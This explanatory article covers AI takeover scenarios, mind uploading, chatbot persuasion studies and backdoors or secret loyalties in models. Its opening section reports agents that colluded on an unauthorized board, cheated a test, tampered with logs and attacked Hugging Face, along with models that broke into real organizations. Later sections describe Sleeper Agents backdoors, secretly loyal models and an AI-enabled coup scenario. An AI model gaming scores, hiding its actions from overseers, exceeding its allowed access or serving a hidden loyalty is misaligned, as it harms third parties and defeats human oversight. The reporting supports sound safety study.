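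About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they began exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they found within four hours a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days collaborating on ways to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked.

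Several parts of the takeover argument appear here on a small scale. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems, but they pursued the score, and access to another company's computers, allies and altered records were all useful for that. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This is almost exactly what Omohundro predicted, and it doesn't require anyone to have given the agents a desire for power.

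Equally important parts of a takeover were missing. The agents were pursuing a test score, a goal that would be complete within days. There is no sign that they were trying to survive, keep what they had gained or govern anyone. They did nothing in the physical world, and OpenAI contained them once it knew what had happened. The company could have switched them off at any time, but by its account it didn't work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

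Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Three of its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, and malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. The company had set up the tests incorrectly, so models that were supposed to attack practice targets could reach real ones.

People disagree about whether to call such episodes a loss of control or poor configuration. California's attorney general has used the phrase "loss of control" about OpenAI in court. "Poor configuration" fits Anthropic's account and suggests that engineers can fix the problem by building better test environments. A faulty setup explains how an agent could reach a real company, but whether it also explains the attack depends on what the agent could tell about its situation. If the agent had every reason to think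 the company was a practice target, it was doing what its makers had asked, and they were at fault. If it had signs that the target was real or off limits and carried on, the people running the test had lost control of it in the sense that matters for a takeover, even if a better setup would have stopped it.

The unauthorized message board and the attempts to alter logs make the second description more plausible in the Hugging Face case than it would be in a simple mix-up over targets. According to Scripps News, OpenAI reported more cases of misalignment in September, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". Better test environments would limit the damage such a model could do without changing what it was trying to do.

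Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get. Carlsmith gave his fourth premise a probability of only 65%, partly because he expected a good number of such warnings before any trillion-dollar failure and thought people might respond in time. The attack did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so whether the premise holds now depends partly on how developers and governments respond to it.

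To respond well, they would need to know why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators of a case like this should find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At the current pace of releases, a developer could replace the model before anyone had explained its behavior.

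## Could people be absorbed into computers?

Nobody can copy a person into a computer today, and one optimistic estimate puts the first emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s. Brain implants already exist. They help paralyzed people type and speak, but they don't merge anyone with an AI. People who talk about being "absorbed into the cloud" are mixing up brain emulation and brain implants.

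*Mind uploading*, or *whole brain emulation*, means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer that runs it. Merging means connecting a living brain to a machine through an implant, so the person stays in their own body. Replacement means digital minds take over from people, whether or not those minds began as copies of people. People could in principle refuse an upload or an implant, but they might have no say in being replaced.

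### From a brain to a program

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which they divided into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviews the progress since then and stresses that researchers also need recordings from living brains.

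Technicians would first have to preserve the brain with chemicals after death, then remove it and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick, about a thousandth of the width of a hair. This would destroy the brain, so the original body would be dead whether or not the later steps worked, and nobody could recover anything the scan missed.

Microscopes then photograph every slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image one mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay written with an AI model, estimates that a single microscope would need roughly 190,000 years to image a human brain. A newer technique swells the tissue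 to 20 times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the synapses. The essay estimates that 16,000 microscopes of an improved design could scan a human brain this way in a year.

Next, software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has far more branches. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours. According to Schons, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts the human work about 80-fold. That would still leave about 17,500 years of full-time work for one person, but he expects further automation to remove most of it.

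The fourth step is to write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, with values for things like the strength of each synapse. The last is to run them all together. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. It took around ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. But the team had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. The run showed that a big enough computer can handle the arithmetic, but it didn't produce a copy of the author.

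Real wiring maps are much smaller. The best known covers a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex and was published in April 2025 after seven years of work. According to the Allen Institute, it contains half a billion synapses and about 4 kilometers of axons, the fibers that carry signals away from neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports a newer map of over 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly.

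| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten worms | All |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, about 120,000 neurons | 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 | 0.00007% |

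The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm, in the 1980s, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring that down to a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about a cent, a much larger proportional drop than that of the past forty years.

### What a wiring map leaves out

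Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Researchers don't know what most of the numbers in the equations for its neurons should be. Computing power isn't the obstacle, because the worm has only 302 neurons.

A wiring map made with an electron microscope shows which neurons connect, but it reveals little about the chemicals a neuron releases or the receptors that receive them. These chemicals and receptors largely determine how strong a connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Hormones and similar substances can also change how a whole circuit behaves without altering its wiring.

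One remedy is to record every neuron in a living animal and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. Nobody has recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, and they last minutes or hours. When the worm is free to crawl, the share drops below a third because the worm twists too much for the software to follow. Recording every neuron in a human brain will probably remain impossible for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to work out what each neuron does from its shape and chemistry. Schons describes that approach as speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

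Learning is even harder to copy. Most models keep their synapses fixed, so even a good one could react for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. To model learning, scientists would have to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show synapses in full detail work only on dead tissue. The 2026 essay suggests that a copy with slightly wrong rules for learning would probably resemble someone who takes a mind-altering drug for a long time. It would be recognizably the same person at first, but its mood and character would gradually change.

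Schons puts the first accurate emulation of a fly or young fish three to eight years away, the first convincing mouse in the 2030s, and the first human in the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to work like a generic human brain rather than a particular person's, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains.

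Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an *emulation*, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a *simulation*, which only has to produce similar output. Their example is a chatbot trained on someone's diary. If a friend asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there. The same distinction applies to a Stanford University plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain, which The Transmitter covered in November (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The team will spend five years collecting data and wants to train a model on it. Such a model could be useful to medicine without containing anyone's memories.

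### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 a cofounder of the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

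The neurons and their wiring came from a real fly. But the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on and off. If the brain model sent a badly timed signal, the body would still turn it into a normal step. The glowing brain activity in the video came from a second model that wasn't controlling the body. Carboncopies promotes research on brain emulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down a success.

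A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes the chief executive's admission that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team couldn't trace its motor neurons to the muscles. It also quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, as saying he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

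*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a lifelike walk proves little about the brain model. The team connected a model based on the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body. They assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained a separate neural network to convert the worm's output into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one. The trained network had done all the learning, and the team thinks a randomly wired brain would have worked just as well. One reviewer wrote that the paper's main purpose was to dispel Eon's claims. Eon relied on ready-made routines and Brunton's team on training, but in both systems something other than the brain model could produce the walk.

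A less famous model is better evidence of progress. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a model with a fly's complete wiring. The resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

Nobody has emulated a mouse brain either. The Decoder reported that Eon hoped to do so within two years. A US National Institutes of Health program aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would have to work without a complete map or make one far faster than anyone else expects.

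### Would the copy be conscious?

Chalmers (2014) says in *Mind Uploading* that even if uploading technology worked perfectly, a person considering it would still have to ask whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be her.

He defends *functionalism*, the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. He begins by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Her behavior never changes, and she keeps saying that she is conscious, even when she has no biological neurons left.

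If the final system isn't conscious, her consciousness must have disappeared suddenly or faded. A sudden loss would mean that one tiny part made the difference between a full inner life and none. Fading would mean that at some stage she might, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the roses were red. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would probably survive.

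The argument is weakest where it relies on what the woman says, because the chips would make her say the same words whether or not she felt anything. Chalmers assumes that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about her own experience. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind after brain damage but insist that they can see, are badly wrong about theirs, although unlike the woman with the chips, they bump into furniture. He also assumes that a chip can copy everything relevant about a neuron, which nobody has shown.

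Other philosophers think consciousness needs a living body. They doubt that a simulated brain would feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, and that consciousness is more like computing than like wetness. The rainstorm comparison therefore helps only if we already know whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

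Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* that being a subject of experience means being an organism that keeps itself alive and resists decay. On their view, a machine that begs not to be switched off is only imitating such an organism. They are writing about AI, but their argument would also apply to uploads. It rests on the view that experience is the basic stuff of reality, and they acknowledge that data alone can't establish which view of reality is correct. Someone who doesn't share that starting point has little reason to accept their conclusion. It is also unclear how their argument applies to the woman with the chips, who still has a heartbeat and a metabolism.

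No experiment can currently decide between these views, because no instrument detects consciousness. Chalmers still thinks that once people's friends have been partly uploaded and seem normal, few will believe that uploading destroys consciousness. If the biological view is right, that would be a disaster, because people would keep volunteering for a procedure that left no one conscious, and every copy would recommend it.

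### Would the copy be you?

A conscious copy of a person might still be someone else. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him. Afterward there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the upload had killed BioDave, DigiDave would be exactly the same. If he isn't Dave when BioDave survives, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave.

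Some philosophers think a person survives as whatever later being is most closely connected to him, so DigiDave, the upload, is Dave only if BioDave, the original, is gone. They accept the odd result that whether a man is still alive can depend on what happens to somebody else.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit had a different answer. He imagined a person whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into separate bodies, both of which wake up with the person's memories and character. They can't both be identical to the original, since they aren't identical to each other. Yet the original hasn't suffered anything like an ordinary death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation of memory and character, rather than identity, and that this relation can hold between one person and two successors. On this view, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. That might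 comfort him before the scan, but it doesn't settle which of them legally owns the house.

Gradual replacement makes it seem more plausible that a person could survive uploading. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, there is no month in which he obviously dies. If he survives that, he should presumably survive the same process over a few hours, or a few minutes, and it becomes hard to explain why he would die if it happened all at once. But someone who is sure that instant uploading only makes a copy can reverse the argument and conclude that slow uploading also only makes a copy, and that Dave dies gradually.

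Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before any upload that destroyed his brain. He is fairly confident that he would survive a gradual upload. Philosophers in general are more pessimistic. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 54% said uploading would be death and 27% said survival. Nobody knows how to develop the gradual method, which would require billions of tiny devices that could each learn to imitate a living neuron and then replace it. All current work on mapping whole brains at this level of detail starts with a dead brain.

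### Joining brains to machines

Implants avoid the copying problem because the brain stays where it is, and they already exist. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Newer implants read signals from the brain so that a paralyzed person can control a computer.

Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk cofounded, gave its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, a brain implant in January 2024 and said two years later that 21 people had joined its trials. Arbaugh controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second in the company's test, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco turned two paralyzed women's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. That is a remarkable gain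 for someone who can't talk, but a healthy person can already communicate faster by speaking.

Electrode implants of this kind typically record about 1,000 neurons at a time, according to Schons, or one in every 86 million in the brain. None of these implants reads a person's memories or beliefs.

Musk presents Neuralink both as a medical company and as protection against AI. He argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people behind because they communicate so slowly, for example by typing with their thumbs, and that a fast enough connection to computers would let them keep up. Sam Altman wrote in a 2017 essay, "The Merge", that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for humanity, because two species that both want to dominate will end up in conflict. In 2026 his company OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a startup he helped to found, which aims to connect with neurons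 using ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes.

A faster connection may not help much, though. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, talking or solving a puzzle. If they are right, the slow part is the brain itself. Chalmers similarly writes that people who want to match the speed of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

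A merger also seems unlikely to protect anyone from a hostile AI. An implant doesn't give its owner any control over the AI's goals, and if it can send signals into the brain, it gives the AI one more thing to break into. Altman's argument is stronger if AI systems come to depend on the people they are connected to, but a much faster system would have little reason to wait for its human partner.

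Ray Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge by 2045 and sees this as ordinary human progress. "We expand how we think," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which notes that he advises Subsense, a company working on links between brains and computers. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if it happened slowly and each stage followed naturally from the last. Schneider worries that people could go too far without noticing, which could happen even if each step were small and comfortable.

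### Cheap copies, and who owns the computers

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of uploads, which he calls "ems" (emulated people), in *The Age of Em* (2016). Once an em has learned to be a good lawyer, a company can make as many copies of her as it likes, each already trained. Competition between copies then pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people, and their economy to double every month or so. Biological humans would lose their jobs, and those with investments would live on them. Hanson doesn't consider this a catastrophe, since he thinks most ems would find their lives worth living, but many readers have found it horrifying.

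His wage argument is sound if copies are cheap, but at first they would be expensive. The 2026 essay estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of the em's work costs $40,000. The price would have to fall a thousandfold before the em could compete with a lawyer who earns $40 an hour. If it halved every two years, that would take about 20 years. Hanson also assumed that emulations would come before other kinds of human-level AI. If one of those comes first, companies will already have a cheaper way to replace the lawyer without emulating a person.

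In the early years, only governments and very rich people would be able to afford an emulation. Later, the worry would be that people feel pressured to get implants, even without a law requiring them, because employers prefer applicants who have them. A worker who refused could be in the same position as someone who won't use email.

Ownership is probably the most serious of the social fears. An upload would live on somebody's computers, and the owner could pause, copy, edit or delete her. She would need the law to give her the protection from this that people now get simply by having bodies. Some implant patients have already experienced a mild version of this dependence. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its artificial retinas when it ran short of money, and *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that more than 350 patients had been left with obsolete devices in their eyes.

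Some people have equally large hopes for uploading. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* suggests that emulation could free memory and thought from the limits of biology, though it adds that this is a long way off. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a robot surgeon that moves a conscious patient's mind into a computer layer by layer. He also thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, and was content for them to inherit the world even if no one uploaded.

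That is the replacement scenario, described by someone who likes it. How bad it would be depends largely on who is right about consciousness. If functionalists are right, such a world could be full of conscious minds, though that wouldn't console people who hadn't agreed to be replaced. If Bekkers and Ciaunica are right, no one would be there to experience any of the activity in it.

### Why so few people treat this as a near danger

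People who work on AI risk mostly expect other things to happen first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The 2026 essay puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI, and predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. On that timeline, AGI would arrive before anyone had emulated a human brain.

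A superintelligence could speed up work on brain emulation, but much of that work is physical. Chemicals need weeks to soak through a brain, neurons take months to mature in a dish, and a careful team would test everything on mice first. The essay's most optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation would come about six months after superintelligence arrives, but its author thinks it is more likely to take over a year.

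The same obstacles make it very unlikely that a machine could absorb people against their will. By the essay's estimate, scanning one brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. An AI able to do that to millions of unwilling people would already have defeated humanity, and it is hard to see what it would gain by scanning them. Implants need a surgeon and a consenting patient, so they can't spread as quickly or as quietly as a chatbot.

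The essay leaves aside how emulations might later affect society and whether they would have rights. Those questions could suddenly become urgent if a superintelligence made uploading cheap, because a law that treats an upload as its owner's property would apply to the first person who woke up in a computer.

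## Could an AI control people without their noticing?

There is no evidence that any AI system secretly controls people. In experiments, chatbots change opinions better than expert human persuaders do, but the typical change is around ten points on a 100-point scale, and most of it fades within months. The more serious fear is that people could secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves and use them to take over an institution or even a country.

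The popular picture of an AI controlling people comes from films. Dominican Republic Post's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, opens with *Transcendence* (2014). In the film, anti-technology terrorists fatally shoot Will Caster, an AI researcher, and his wife Evelyn uploads his mind to a quantum computer. After his body dies, she connects the computer to the internet. Over two years he builds a laboratory town in the desert and heals people with microscopic machines, which also let him link their minds to his and act through them. Evelyn grows afraid of him and infects herself with a computer virus that will destroy him if he uploads her. He accepts the virus to save a friend, he and Evelyn die, and the world's technology shuts down. His last words suggest that he had been trying to repair the environment for her sake.

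Nobody can link minds with microscopic machines, and Evelyn and the FBI both notice the control in the film. But parts of the story have realistic counterparts. A chatbot could steer the public by persuading people or making them depend on it. An AI could gain hidden influence inside an institution whose staff rely on its work. A few people could also use AI to do either, which is perhaps closest to the film, because Will starts out as a man with a very powerful computer.

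Each of these would amount to control only if the system reached the people who matter, its influence lasted, its copies pushed in the same direction, and nobody able to stop it found out.

| Condition | A chatbot steers the public | An AI has hidden influence in an institution | A small group uses AI to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Partly met: hundreds of millions use chatbots, but far fewer ask about politics | Partly met: officials read and draft with AI, but still make the decisions | Not met: armies and ministries still depend on people |
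| Influence that lasts | Not met for single conversations, unknown for years of daily use | Met for as long as the institution keeps using the system | Unknown: a hidden loyalty would have to survive retraining |
| Coordination between copies | Met for a simple bias, not shown for a secret plan | Met for a simple bias, not shown for a secret plan | Shown only in small test models |
| Failure of detection | Unlikely for a bias broad enough to matter | Possible for a rare trigger | Possible if the plotters control the tests |

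If a company trains a bias into a model, its copies can coordinate without communicating, because the same bias appears in every conversation. Following a plan that changes with events is harder, because the copies would have to share information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July shared information on a message board, which left investigators more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

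The UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points further than a control group, and the March 2025 version moved them 11.8 points further. Reading a 200-word message from a model had about a third less effect than talking to it.

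In these experiments, telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it about a participant's opinions, age and party added only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that an AI will learn each person's weak spots.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, though, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also paired a small open model with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The small model then persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Since a model of that size can run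 on a laptop, a propagandist wouldn't need a large AI company's help.

The institute and Oxford University then compared AI with skilled people, including debaters and canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

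| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Further points by which AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. But when the AI had to wait about 90 seconds and keep its messages to roughly 50 words, as the debaters did, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. At full speed, it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed. Its advantage seems to come from how many arguments it can produce, not from special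 insight into the listener.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

A common objection to the whole scenario is that people resist persuasion, and these experiments only partly support it. Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The debaters had picked topics they expected to win, so the figure would probably be lower for questions people care deeply about. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

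Time is a better defense, because most of the AI's effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their own participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations four and a half months later.

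Most of these experiments concerned policies, but chatbots can also affect how people plan to vote. David Rand of Cornell University worked on a study in which a chatbot tried to turn Kamala Harris supporters towards Donald Trump, and Trump supporters towards Harris, some months before the 2024 election. He told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that conversations of about six minutes had three to four times the effect of a standard political ad.

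### Why a few points could decide an election

A person who moves from 35 to 45 on a 100-point scale of support is still opposed, but small shifts across an electorate can change who wins.

Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, and a chatbot persuades 3% of those who talk to it to switch to the other candidate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The result then depends on how many people talk to the chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a firm whose 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations. In a Pew Research Center survey from October, 8% of American adults had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026).

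| Who talks to the chatbot | Conversations | Votes switched | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many people as answered the texts | 35,000 | 1,050 | 0.04 points |
| 8% of voters | 400,000 | 12,000 | 0.48 points |
| Every voter | 5,000,000 | 150,000 | 6 points |

In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, or 0.24 points. A chatbot that talked to 8% of voters and always favored his opponent could have reversed that result by changing the votes of just 3% of the people it talked to. If the conversations had taken place a month before the vote and only 40% of the effect had lasted, the margin would have shifted by 0.19 points, and Biden would still have won.

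So a chatbot could decide an election without controlling anyone if the race was very close, the conversations took place late in the campaign, and no rival chatbot was arguing for the other side. To control the state's politics, it would have to decide election after election, including those with a ten-point margin, while the losers did nothing in response.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside experiments. At least part of the explanation is that the experiments paid people to take part, while a campaign's chatbot has to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else. Only about one in 86 texts from the firm in the CBS report led to a conversation.

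His objection has less force for people's own chatbots, because people choose to use them. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports a Yale University study in which about 2,500 regular chatbot users from 35 states looked for information about their Senate races. Some 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. After users described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study shows that companies have an opportunity to influence voters, but the researchers didn't test the recommendations for political bias, so it doesn't show that any company has done so.

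### Does dependence make influence last?

Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening could be influenced again before the last effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Until that research exists, the best evidence comes from *companion chatbots*, products such as Replika that act as a friend or partner.

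Some users become dependent on AI systems. One person quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding of a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being, because users spend less time with other people.

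A randomized trial gives less cause for alarm. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. But lonely people who seek out a companion may react differently from people who are assigned one.

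The companies have a motive to encourage dependence, because they earn more when people stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps gave manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt. These replies kept people talking without any AI having to plan the manipulation.

When people depend on a chatbot, whoever can change it has power over them. A company could in principle use an attachment built up over years to promote a product or a candidate. It would have to do so gently, because attached users are quick to notice changes. Replika users have reported intense feelings of loss after the company abruptly altered its product, but a slow change in the advice a companion gives would be much harder to notice.

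### Hidden influence inside institutions

An AI that works for a government can affect policy without reaching many people. Suppose an official is deciding on a new rule and asks an AI to summarize 4,000 public comments. If the summary leaves out the best objections, she may make a different decision, even though every sentence she reads is true. She has no reason to suspect anything unless she reads the comments herself.

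Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that AI models already shape what policymakers read, draft and decide. It distinguishes three kinds of hidden objective. An ideological bias affects a model's answers generally. A *backdoor* makes the model act covertly when a particular trigger appears. A *secret loyalty* makes it favor a particular person or organization whenever it can.

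Backdoors are possible with current methods. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior.

The evidence on secret loyalties is more limited. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. According to the paper, people can already train simple loyalties into openly available models, and auditors miss these loyalties if they can only question the model. In one experiment, researchers trained small models to encourage extreme and harmful actions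 in favor of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Monitoring the training data exposed the loyalty, but questioning the models rarely did.

The paper also mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This appears to be Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users saw it search for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had looked for what xAI or Musk might think because it had no opinions of its own, and changed the model's instructions. If xAI's explanation is right, a model can start to favor its owner without anyone intending it. People found out within days because Grok displayed its searches, which a model with a real secret loyalty presumably wouldn't do.

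Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secret loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model can choose what to do. The experimental models score low on both. A dangerous model would have to judge for itself when the interests of whoever it serves were at stake and how to advance them without being caught. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a model.

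### A coup with AI help

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize a country. Coups have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the government, and these helpers can refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need fewer people's consent.

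"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main dangers. A head of state could openly replace human staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could plant secret loyalties in systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

A secret loyalty might work like this. An executive at the leading AI company has a model trained to favor him. That model does much of the work on the next one and passes the loyalty on, so few employees have to know. The army, the police and several ministries then buy systems built on the later models. The systems do their jobs well for years, but during a political crisis they begin following his orders instead of the government's.

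Very little of this is possible now. Armies would first have to hand over so much to AI that human soldiers could no longer stop the machines, and the loyalty would have to survive every round of retraining and testing. The preparations could stay secret, but the coup would be obvious to everyone.

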